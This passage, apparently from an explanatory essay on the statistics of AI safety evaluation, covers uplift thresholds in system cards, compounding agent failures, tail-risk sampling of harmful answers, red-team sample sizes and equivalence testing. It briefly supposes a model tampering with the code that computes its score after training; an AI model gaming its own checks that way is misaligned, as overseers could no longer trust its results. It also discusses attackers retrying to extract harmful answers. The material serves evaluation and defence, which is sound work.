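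The labels are a poor guide to safety because they don't account for what the behaviour is or how often it will occur, although they are easy to apply and researchers can't change them after seeing the results. If a model helps with 1% of harmful requests, that rate would have to rise to about 4% before d reached 0.2 and the change counted as "small". Over 10 million harmful requests, that increase would mean about 300,000 extra harmful answers. For the model that rated lies with a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale would also count as "small". Cohen offered the labels as a fallback for researchers who had no better way to judge the size of an effect, which is rarely true of an evaluator who knows how people use a model.

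### Uplift multiples for biological weapons

Developers rarely publish how large a difference would change their assessment. Anthropic did so in the Opus 4 card for "uplift", or how much better people perform with a model than without it. It concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Its alternative criterion for significant risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more.

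To measure uplift, Anthropic ran a trial with groups of 8 to 10 people hired through two outside firms. They had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

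The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Opus 4 was below the limit of 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That caution seems right for such a small trial.

A multiple is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the controls had scored 20% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have been an uplift of 3.2 times, above the acceptable range. If they had scored 30%, the uplift would have been 2.1 times. With 8 to 10 people per group, one or two unusually good or bad plans could shift the score by five points. Anthropic reports "±13%" for both groups' scores but doesn't define the figure, so readers can't calculate how uncertain the multiple is.

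No result in this trial could have reached the upper threshold of 5 times. The control average was 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the Claude group would have given an uplift of only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, 0.8 was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. Only the lower threshold could affect the decision. An evaluator who sets a margin as a ratio should check that the test can produce a result above it.

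The trial also measured the quality of a written plan, not success in making a weapon. All participants made critical errors. Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, which also involve practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It still adopted a similar threshold, to be cautious, but admitted that it didn't know how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

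Human trials like this are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In the Opus 5 card a year later, Anthropic defined the corresponding threshold in words, as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. It ran only automated tests because Opus 5 did not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Automated tests can also have cut-offs. For one set of virology images, Anthropic called a result notable if the model matched the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 5 scored 59%. The score shows that the model answers these questions better than the average expert, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice.

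### A twofold acceleration of AI research

Anthropic also specifies how large a speedup in AI research would matter. According to the Opus 5 card, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating the research. For the second case, Anthropic looks for a sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of its own progress that is attributable to AI.

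The qualifier "sustained" rules out a single good month, and "AI-attributable" rules out progress that comes from hiring people or buying more chips. Doubling the overall pace is also much harder than doubling one person's output. Suppose AI makes programming five times as fast, but programming is only 40% of the work and the rest can't speed up. The whole project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time at all, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says that the speed-up it sees is concentrated in engineering, with less in research judgement.

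Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI and says that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 for ten working days. It asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, or would do so now, but its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's result therefore supports the general conclusion that there was no dramatic acceleration more than it supports the specific twofold figure.

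ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data, published in November, found that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. AI did not necessarily cause all of that speedup. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

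A few days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amendment to the company's stock market prospectus of 10 November, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. Anthropic had named the figure of 2 in advance, but a number alone did not settle whether to apply it to present measurements or to a forecast, and the answer depended on that choice.

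### Whether developers can set margins to suit themselves

Critics can object that all these margins are arbitrary, and that a developer will choose one its model passes. If the friendly sentence raises agreement with false claims by 1.5 points, the developer can say afterwards that only an increase of at least 2 points would have mattered.

Anthropic's past thresholds give the objection some support. The company used to rely on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, since a model that failed them could hardly speed up research much. Recent models beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer bases its decision on them. This is reasonable, because passing such a test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so the test is no longer informative once models pass it. But the most important evidence is now the company's own experience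 of using the model, along with internal measures that it publishes only in part, for competitive reasons. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company is "going on vibes" now that the tests are saturated.

Anthropic has also reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons. It calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one, according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 card reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. That may well be right, but readers have to place a lot of trust in a developer that rewrites its own threshold and then judges its own models against it.

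Evaluators still have reason to set a margin. A developer who releases a model accepts its difference from the old one, so a margin exists in practice even if nobody has written it down. Testing against zero is no more neutral, since it sets the margin at zero.

Developers can also make margins much harder to manipulate by fixing them in advance. Lin recommends that researchers register their design and analysis plan before collecting data, because model answers are so cheap that they can easily try many analyses and report the best one. Researchers still developing their prompts can register in two stages, first the plan for building and validating the test and then the final experiment. A developer could set a margin the same way, using the first stage to learn which units make sense and how the baseline behaves, then publishing the margin and the reasons for it before the main test.

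A developer with good reason to change a margin or a test later can apply the old and new versions to the same data and publish both results. Anthropic did part of this in the biological trial. When Deloitte updated its grading scheme, Anthropic also reported the uplift of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the new scheme (1.53 times), so that readers could compare the three models on one scale.

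Some details are not published because they are dangerous or commercially valuable. Anthropic keeps some of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks secret, but shares the full assessment with outside testing partners. McCandlish accepts that the many redactions in METR's November analysis make it harder for others to check, but argues that the full version could help competitors go faster.

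The strongest protection is to have someone other than the developer set the margin. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could block the training or release of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable. They would have to define "unacceptable" and could be too lenient or too strict, but they wouldn't earn money from the release. They would also need much better access than outsiders usually have. For example, METR drafted its own summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

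Even without a regulator, readers can apply their own margins if the developer publishes the estimate in raw units with its confidence interval. The interval for the friendly sentence runs from about 1.3 to 1.7 points, so a reader who would tolerate 2 points can accept the sentence, while one who would tolerate only 1 can reject it.

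## When a very small difference does matter

Evaluators usually measure an effect per answer, but the harm may depend on many answers together, such as those in a month of traffic, a task with a thousand steps, or ten thousand attempts by an attacker. A difference that is negligible in a single answer can be large across that many.

### Many exposures

The simplest case is a small cost that occurs very often. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath, 2025) tested whether politeness changes the length of a model's answers, which matters to businesses because they pay for each token. The researchers took 15,961 real prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each one in the opposite tone, and gave both versions to the same model. After adjustment for prompt length, non-polite prompts produced answers 14.4 tokens longer.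 Answers averaged about 490 tokens with a standard deviation of 290, so Cohen's d is only 0.05.

At $12 per million output tokens, 14 extra tokens cost $0.000168. Alavi and colleagues multiply this by 2.2 billion queries a day and get about $369,000 a day, or $11 million a month.

The multiplication is correct, but the total is probably too high. It compares all prompts being non-polite with all prompts being polite, but 21% of the prompts in the sample were already polite. Polite prompts also tend to be longer, and longer prompts get slightly longer answers, so a customer pays for the difference before any adjustment for prompt length, which is 12.4 tokens. With both corrections, the total falls to about $8 million a month. Some of that may come from the rewriting rather than from politeness, because GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the polite version in 79% of the pairs. Testing rewrites that didn't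 change politeness would have shown how much rewriting alone affects answer length.

A business that sends a million prompts a month would pay about $150 extra, which it can ignore, but the total across all customers might matter to OpenAI.

Token costs add up, but other effects may not. If one conversation with a model shifts a user's opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, a hundred conversations might shift it by 10 points, or by only 0.1 points if the conversations after the first have no further effect. The developer has to measure the total shift over repeated conversations.

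### Repetition over a long task

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. If each step fails with probability p, the steps are independent, and any failure ruins the task, then the probability that the agent fails within t steps is

1 − (1 − p)^t

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% per step fails on about 63% of 1,000-step tasks (1 − 0.999^1000). If a change to the model raises the per-step rate by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.2%, the agent fails on about 86% of those tasks, an increase of 23 points.

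The increase is largest for tasks of roughly this length. With 10 steps, the failure rates are only 1% and 2%, and with 10,000 steps both agents almost always fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this pattern as a half-life. If the failure rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, the half-life is 693 steps.

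*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula and states its assumptions, which are that every step has the same accuracy, that failures are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Independence means that a failure at one step doesn't change the probability of failure at any other. Without it, an average failure rate of 0.1% per step could mean that anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of 1,000-step runs fail. The share is 0.1% if one run in a thousand goes wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, and 100% if every run contains exactly one failed step.

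In real tests, the formula can greatly underestimate pass rates. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated business software. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, excluding chains that no model ever passed. If subtasks were independent and each had a 93% pass rate, models would pass only 23% of these chains. A more careful prediction, which multiplies the pass rates of the particular subtasks in each chain, was still 33 percentage points too low.

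Part of this gap comes from how the test works. The grader checks only the final result and the earlier results that the chain depends on, so an agent can skip some of the work. Successful runs on the longest chains typically needed 14 calls to the software. Failures also weren't spread evenly over the steps. In 77% of failed runs, the agent had brought the software to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

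Recovery from errors can matter even more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that can repair an error at any later step until the error ruins the task. Suppose the agent makes an error on 0.1% of steps, and at each later step an unrepaired error has a 45% chance of being repaired and a 5% chance of ruining the task. Only one error in ten then ruins the task, and the agent fails on about 10% of 1,000-step tasks, compared with 63% if every error ruined the task. But the paper cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one.

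*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established fact. It finds that runs tend to go either well or catastrophically wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. The formula therefore gives developers a reason to worry about a small difference per step, but they have to run whole tasks to measure the damage.

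### Users and attackers who try again

Anyone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask for another. Suppose a model endorses a user's bad investment plan 5% of the time, and an update raises this to 6%. A user who asks up to ten times and stops at the first endorsement has a 40% chance of getting one before the update and a 46% chance after it. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated steps, except that the user decides how many attempts to make.

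Attackers can be far more persistent. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they recorded each model's most probable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

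| Model | Most probable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Retries can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but with about 1,000 or more samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen.

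Another language model judged the answers, and the right-hand column is very sensitive to its errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never said anything harmful. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer errors than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but even a lower error rate would inflate the figures. The models tested are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

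Retries most help attackers who can recognise success. A criminal who wants a program that steals passwords can run each version to see whether it works, but someone who wants to build a weapon may not be able to tell which of 10,000 sets of instructions is correct. Where attackers can check the answers, the developer should set the margin for the probability of at least one success in a realistic number of attempts.

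### A small average that hides a large effect

An average increase of 0.1 percentage points in the rate of bad answers could mean that the rate rises by that much on every prompt. It could also mean that the model goes from never giving a bad answer to always giving one on 1 prompt in 1,000, while the other 999 are unaffected. If the affected prompt comes from a user who describes suicidal thoughts, the developer would want to know. A test with 500 randomly chosen prompts has a 61% chance of containing no affected prompts.

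The probability of a harmful answer can vary enormously between similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but luck is unlikely to explain a factor of 200,000. When the researchers directly sampled answers to the worst rewordings, harmful ones appeared after fewer attempts.

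An evaluator can look for concentrated effects by calculating the difference on each prompt and examining the largest differences. Some of these will be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, 100 answers to each in both conditions and no true effects, the largest apparent increase in a behaviour that occurs about 50% of the time would be about 23 percentage points. The evaluator should therefore collect new answers to the prompts that stand out before drawing conclusions.

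### Severe but rare harm

A small effect can also matter when a single bad outcome would be terrible. Evaluators then have the opposite of the crud problem, because even a very large sample may be too small to detect the effect.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000 relevant requests, and the developer's harm budget allows an increase of at most 1 in 100,000. For 80% power to detect an increase of that size, the number of answers needed from each version is

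n = 2.8² × (0.0001 + 0.00011) / 0.00001²

This is about 16 million. The developer would expect about 1,650 dangerous answers from the old version and 1,810 from the new one, and the test has to distinguish these two counts.

At half a cent per pair of answers, sampling would cost about $82,000, which a large company could afford. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can write 16 million realistic requests. If the developer reuses 1,000 requests, the result applies only to those 1,000. The grader also has to be extremely consistent. If the new version's style raised the grader's false alarm rate by 1 in 100,000, the result would look exactly like the increase the developer is trying to detect. The developer can at least have people read the few thousand flagged answers.

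### What zero failures can show

An evaluator often sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the rule of three.

A model that gives a million answers without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in a million. If it gets 10 million such requests a month, that could mean 30 failures a month.

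In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to published red-team evaluations, which are safety tests where people try to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model with no failures could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Kaur argues that laboratories should report this limit instead of just saying that they saw no harmful answers.

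Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over a more dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous model fails at rate p and the safer one at half that rate. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

For 520 clean answers and p = 1%, the ratio is 0.07, so the result favours the safer model by about 14 to 1. For p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so the result favours the safer model by only 1.3 to 1. For p = 0.01%, the result provides almost no evidence for either model.

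The next table gives the approximate number of independent answers for three different purposes. The last column assumes 80% power at the 5% threshold.

| Failure rate | Clean answers that rule out this rate | Clean answers that favour half this rate by 10 to 1 | Answers per model to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 470,000 |
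| 0.001% | 300,000 | 460,000 | 4.7 million |

Testing for a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many answers. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. That seems right, and more useful than the general complaint that safety benchmarks are worthless. However, these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent and drawn from the population of interest, so finding no failures on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for a different kind of request.

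Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts can extract dangerous help from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the result favours the model being acceptable by 9 to 1. A fixed test with a failure rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. Even if the team makes a hundred attempts, they count as one trial because each builds on the last. But the two success rates are hard to know. Kaur suggests measuring the rate for dangerous models on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and says that laboratories almost never report the result.

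### A tiny rate against a comparison model that shows none

A single failure is sometimes better evidence than a long clean record, as in Kaur's comparison with 520 prompts when the dangerous model's failure rate is below about 0.13%. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the output, which no number of refusals can disprove.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the chance to tamper with the code that calculates its score. The model does so in 0 of 100,000 trials before a new round of training and in 20 of 100,000 afterwards. The difference is only 0.02 percentage points, but if the two rates were equal, the probability that all 20 cases would come from the same version of the model would be about 2 in a million. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is a new rate about five times the old one.

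Here the size of the difference matters much less than its existence. The evaluator made up the scenario, so a rate of 20 in 100,000 is a poor guide to how often the model would tamper in real use. But the 20 cases do show that this training can produce the behaviour, and more training of the same kind might make it common. The evaluator can also read all 20 transcripts to check whether the tampering was deliberate.

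The comparison is only informative if the earlier model was also able to tamper. If it couldn't program well enough to edit the code, that explains why it never tampered, and the training may have improved the model's programming without changing its willingness to cheat.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

When direct sampling is too expensive, researchers can sometimes estimate a rare behaviour from less data. One method is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards harmful answers by adding a vector to its hidden states, then sample from the steered model. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

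estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of answers, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the original and the steered model, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the steered model is 100 times as likely to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and the method typically needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models.

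This gives the probability of harm for one request, but a developer also has to worry about requests that aren't in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a test to forecast the riskiest ones in deployment. They calculate each request's probability p of producing the behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so they can use a test with 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 100,000.

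The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments used the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation, instead of measuring how often the model gave useful instructions.

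The forecast can't account for a kind of request missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt that makes a model comply with a harmful request and occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion real conversations would contain about a hundred. They also checked the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

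Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method is unproven on leading commercial models.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen requests, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into one group for making the forecast and another for checking it. Each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups. Their result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

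### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists have argued about whether small effects deserve attention. In 2022, Götz and colleagues called them "the indispensable foundation for a cumulative psychological science". They compared psychology to genetics, where many genes each contribute a little to a trait. They also argued that pressure to publish large effects encourages bad research practices, and that small effects become important over time and across many people.

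Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, reply that geneticists have a finite set of genes and can measure them accurately, while psychologists have neither advantage. Psychologists' questionnaires are often too coarse to separate a small effect from measurement error, and even a perfect questionnaire would not remove the crud factor, the tendency of psychological variables to correlate slightly with one another. Primbs and colleagues also think that the bad practices come from pressure to publish significant p-values, not from pressure to publish large effects.

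Primbs and colleagues ask for evidence that small effects accumulate. Researchers who study unconscious bias have claimed that its small effects add up over time, but they haven't shown this or explained how it happens. People might get used to an influence, so that later exposures affect them less than the first.

Aspirin, a standard example in this debate, has a correlation of only 0.03 with avoiding heart attacks. Primbs and colleagues repeat Ferguson's comparison of aspirin to a bulletproof vest. A vest makes a large difference to people who get shot, but its average effect is tiny in a study that includes millions of people who never do. They say psychologists rarely include so many people who can't benefit, so a small effect in psychology is less likely to hide a large one. Testing AI models on ordinary traffic is closer to the aspirin case, because most conversations offer no opportunity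 for serious harm.

A further objection is that small studies often get the direction of a small effect wrong. In *Better Accuracy for Better Science*, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2023) imagine a laboratory whose software randomly swaps the labels of the treatment and control groups. Its average squared error is 1 + nδ²/2 times that of a normal laboratory, where n is the number of people per group and δ is the true standardised effect. With 45 people per group and an effect of 0.15, this ratio is only 1.5, and Davis-Stober and colleagues consider any ratio below 3 unacceptable.

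"Random conclusions" is slightly harsh, since the normal laboratory would still get the direction right about 76% of the time in this example. The problem mostly disappears for AI evaluators because they can collect many more answers. A difference of 1 percentage point near 50% is a δ of 0.02, so a ratio of 3 requires 10,000 independent answers per condition, and a million answers give a ratio of about 200. More answers don't remove grading errors or the background level, so those parts of the reply to Götz and colleagues also apply to AI.

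Primbs and colleagues have the better argument, which is that anyone who claims a small effect matters should supply the evidence. It is true that small effects can matter, but that would justify attention to every significant result from a million answers. An AI developer can give more specific evidence because it can count its users' requests, run whole tasks and simulate retries.

### Questions to ask about a small effect

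- **How often will it occur, and do the consequences add up?** A harm budget assumes that they do. An extra fraction of a cent adds up exactly, while a change in a user's opinion may level off.
- **Would one bad outcome be unacceptable?** If so, even a tiny increase matters, and a non-significant result is little comfort unless the sample was large enough to detect it.
- **Does one task or one person get many chances?** A long task can fail at any step, and an attacker can keep asking. The evaluator should measure failures per task or per attacker as well as per answer.
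- **Who is affected?** An average of 0.1 points may be a large effect on a few people. If the largest effects persist in a fresh sample, they need their own margin.
- **Did the comparison model ever do it?** A few clear cases against none can reveal a new behaviour, provided that both models had the same opportunity and ability.
- **Could the grader or an irrelevant change explain it?** An effect smaller than the grader's error or the background level needs a better test before anyone attributes it to the change under study.

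## Testing against a margin instead of zero

Once a developer has decided how large a difference would matter, the significance test can use that figure in place of zero. Collecting more answers then helps show whether a difference is large enough to matter, and no longer makes trivial differences statistically significant.

*Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1954) distinguished statistical significance from "material significance". A statistician who tests whether two populations have the same ratio of males to females doesn't believe the ratios are exactly equal, and wants to reject equality only if it is "false to an extent sufficient to matter". William Gosset, who devised the t-test, similarly wrote in a 1904 report for the brewery where he worked that the certainty an experiment needs depends partly on how important the issues are. The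 report is reprinted in part in *Everything Is Correlated*.

Hodges and Lehmann tested whether a difference was larger than a stated amount. Drug researchers often need to show that a difference is smaller than some amount, for instance that a new version of a medicine works like the old one. The psychologist Lakens writes in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* that drug researchers developed tests for this in the 1970s and 1980s, and that psychologists adopted them much later, when they wanted to publish informative failures to replicate.

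### Three tests on one data set

Suppose an old model and a new model each answer 100,000 different prompts once. The old model gives unsafe answers to 2.0% of its prompts and the new one to 2.2%. The observed difference, d, is 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of

SE = √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.022 × 0.978) / 100,000) = 0.064 points

This analysis treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. If the models had answered each prompt several times, the developer would have to allow for clustering by prompt. Tested against zero, the difference has a z of 3.1 and a p-value of 0.002. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.33 points and the 90% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. The new model is almost certainly less safe on prompts like these, but the difference may be too small to matter.

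Below, δ is the true difference and Δ is the margin, which the developer fixes in advance from the decision at hand.

**The equivalence test** can show that a difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. It suits changes that should leave a model's behaviour alone, such as a move to cheaper hardware. The developer tries to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the margin:

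H₀: δ ≤ −Δ or δ ≥ Δ

This takes two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST:

z_L = (d + Δ)/SE and z_U = (d − Δ)/SE

The developer can rule out a decrease of Δ or more at the 5% level if z_L is above 1.645, and an increase of Δ or more if z_U is below −1.645. The models count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, so evaluators report the larger of the two p-values. With a margin of 0.5 points, z_L is 10.9 and z_U is −4.7. The larger p-value is about one in a million, so the developer can conclude that the difference is too small to matter.

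Running two tests doesn't require a stricter threshold. If the true difference is exactly +Δ, the upper test wrongly succeeds 5% of the time, and requiring the lower test to succeed as well can't increase that rate. Equivalently, the whole 90% interval must lie between −Δ and +Δ, since a 90% interval leaves out 5% on each side, matching the 5% threshold of each test.

Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, then call the result "near-lossless". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) requires an equivalence test, with a margin declared beforehand, to support that claim. A non-significant test against zero is not a substitute for an equivalence test.

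**The minimum-effect test** can show that a difference is larger than the margin. A developer could use it to check whether a safety measure prevents enough unsafe answers to justify its cost. The hypothesis to reject is now

H₀: −Δ ≤ δ ≤ Δ

For an increase, the statistic is z = (d − Δ)/SE. If the developer is looking for differences in either direction, z has to exceed 1.96, which means the whole 95% interval must lie beyond the margin. With a margin of 0.1 points, z is 1.56, so the developer can't conclude that the difference exceeds the margin. The equivalence test also fails at 0.1 points, with a 90% interval that extends to 0.31, so the result is inconclusive. With a margin of 0.05 points, z is 2.3, so the developer can conclude that the new model is worse by enough to matter.

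**The non-inferiority test** is the usual choice for a release, since nobody objects if a new model is much safer than the old one. The developer tries to reject only the hypothesis that the new model is worse by the margin or more:

H₀: δ ≥ Δ

The non-inferiority test is the upper half of the equivalence test. It succeeds if (d − Δ)/SE is below −1.645, or equivalently if the upper end of the 90% interval is below Δ. The new model passes with a margin of 0.5 points but narrowly fails with 0.3. It is significantly less safe than the old model, yet non-inferior to it at the 0.5-point margin. These results are compatible because a difference can be greater than zero and still smaller than half a point.

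A developer who only has to avoid a significant deterioration has a reason to collect fewer answers. Suppose the developer in this example had used only 1,000 prompts per model and found the same rates. The difference would have a p-value of 0.76 against zero, and a careless developer could announce that safety had not changed. The non-inferiority test at 0.5 points would fail (p = 0.32), because the upper end of the 90% interval would be about 1.25 points, so a developer who must pass that test has a reason to collect more answers.

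### The possible verdicts

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) recommends running the equivalence test together with minimum-effect tests in both directions, a procedure that Goeman, Solari and Stijnen proposed for medicine in 2010. Each minimum-effect test gets half of the 5% threshold because a researcher could wrongly find a large effect in either direction. The equivalence test keeps the full 5%, and adding a test against zero requires no further correction.

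The table shows the verdicts for a margin of 0.5 points.

| 95% interval for the increase in unsafe answers | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.70 to 1.10 points | The new model is worse by enough to matter |
| 0.07 to 0.33 points | The new model is worse, but not by enough to matter |
| −0.10 to 0.20 points | Any difference is too small to matter, and its direction is unknown |
| 0.20 to 0.90 points | The new model is worse, perhaps by enough to matter |
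| −0.40 to 0.90 points | The data settle neither the direction nor the importance |

Because the equivalence test uses the 90% interval, a difference can count as too small to matter even if the 95% interval extends slightly past the margin.

An effect can differ clearly from zero even when the data don't show whether it exceeds the margin. PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing*, a teaching chapter, reanalyses a replication of an experiment on whether misleading visual cues make people eat more. The margin was 57 calories, half the effect in the original study. People with the misleading cues ate 63 calories more, with a standard error of 13. This estimate is far from zero and above the margin, but its 90% interval runs from 42 to 84 calories, so the true effect could plausibly be on either side of the margin. Neither the minimum-effect test (p = 0.32) nor the equivalence test (p = 0.68) was significant.

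More data usually resolve such cases, and the amount needed depends on how far the true difference is from the margin. If the new model is truly 0.2 points worse, about 80,000 prompts per model give 80% power to show that the difference isn't zero. Showing that it exceeds 0.1 points takes about 320,000, because the distance is half as large and the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. If the true difference equals the margin, no sample is large enough to resolve the case.

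### Margins in AI research

Several recent studies of language models use equivalence tests, and their results depend heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares language models that differ in how they route each token to specialised subnetworks. Five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss (the measure of prediction error), and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03. Two models that differed only in their training seed had losses 0.013 apart, a difference that is significant when tested against zero but well within a margin of 0.03.

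That study also included a comparison that should fail the equivalence test. Another type of router had a loss 0.033 lower than the best router under study (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041), so the data were precise enough to reveal a difference between routers. Evaluators who claim equivalence should add a control like this, because a test that is insensitive to what a model does will make all models look equivalent.

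A margin helps little when there are few tasks. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compared ways of organising a model's work on 40 tasks, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The estimated difference was exactly 10 points in one version of the analysis, where the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.50, and 9.6 points in another, where it gave 0.47. An estimate equal to the margin always gives a p-value of 0.50. The study's records also contain no outside reason for choosing 10 points, so even a successful test would have left open whether a difference of 9 points was harmless.

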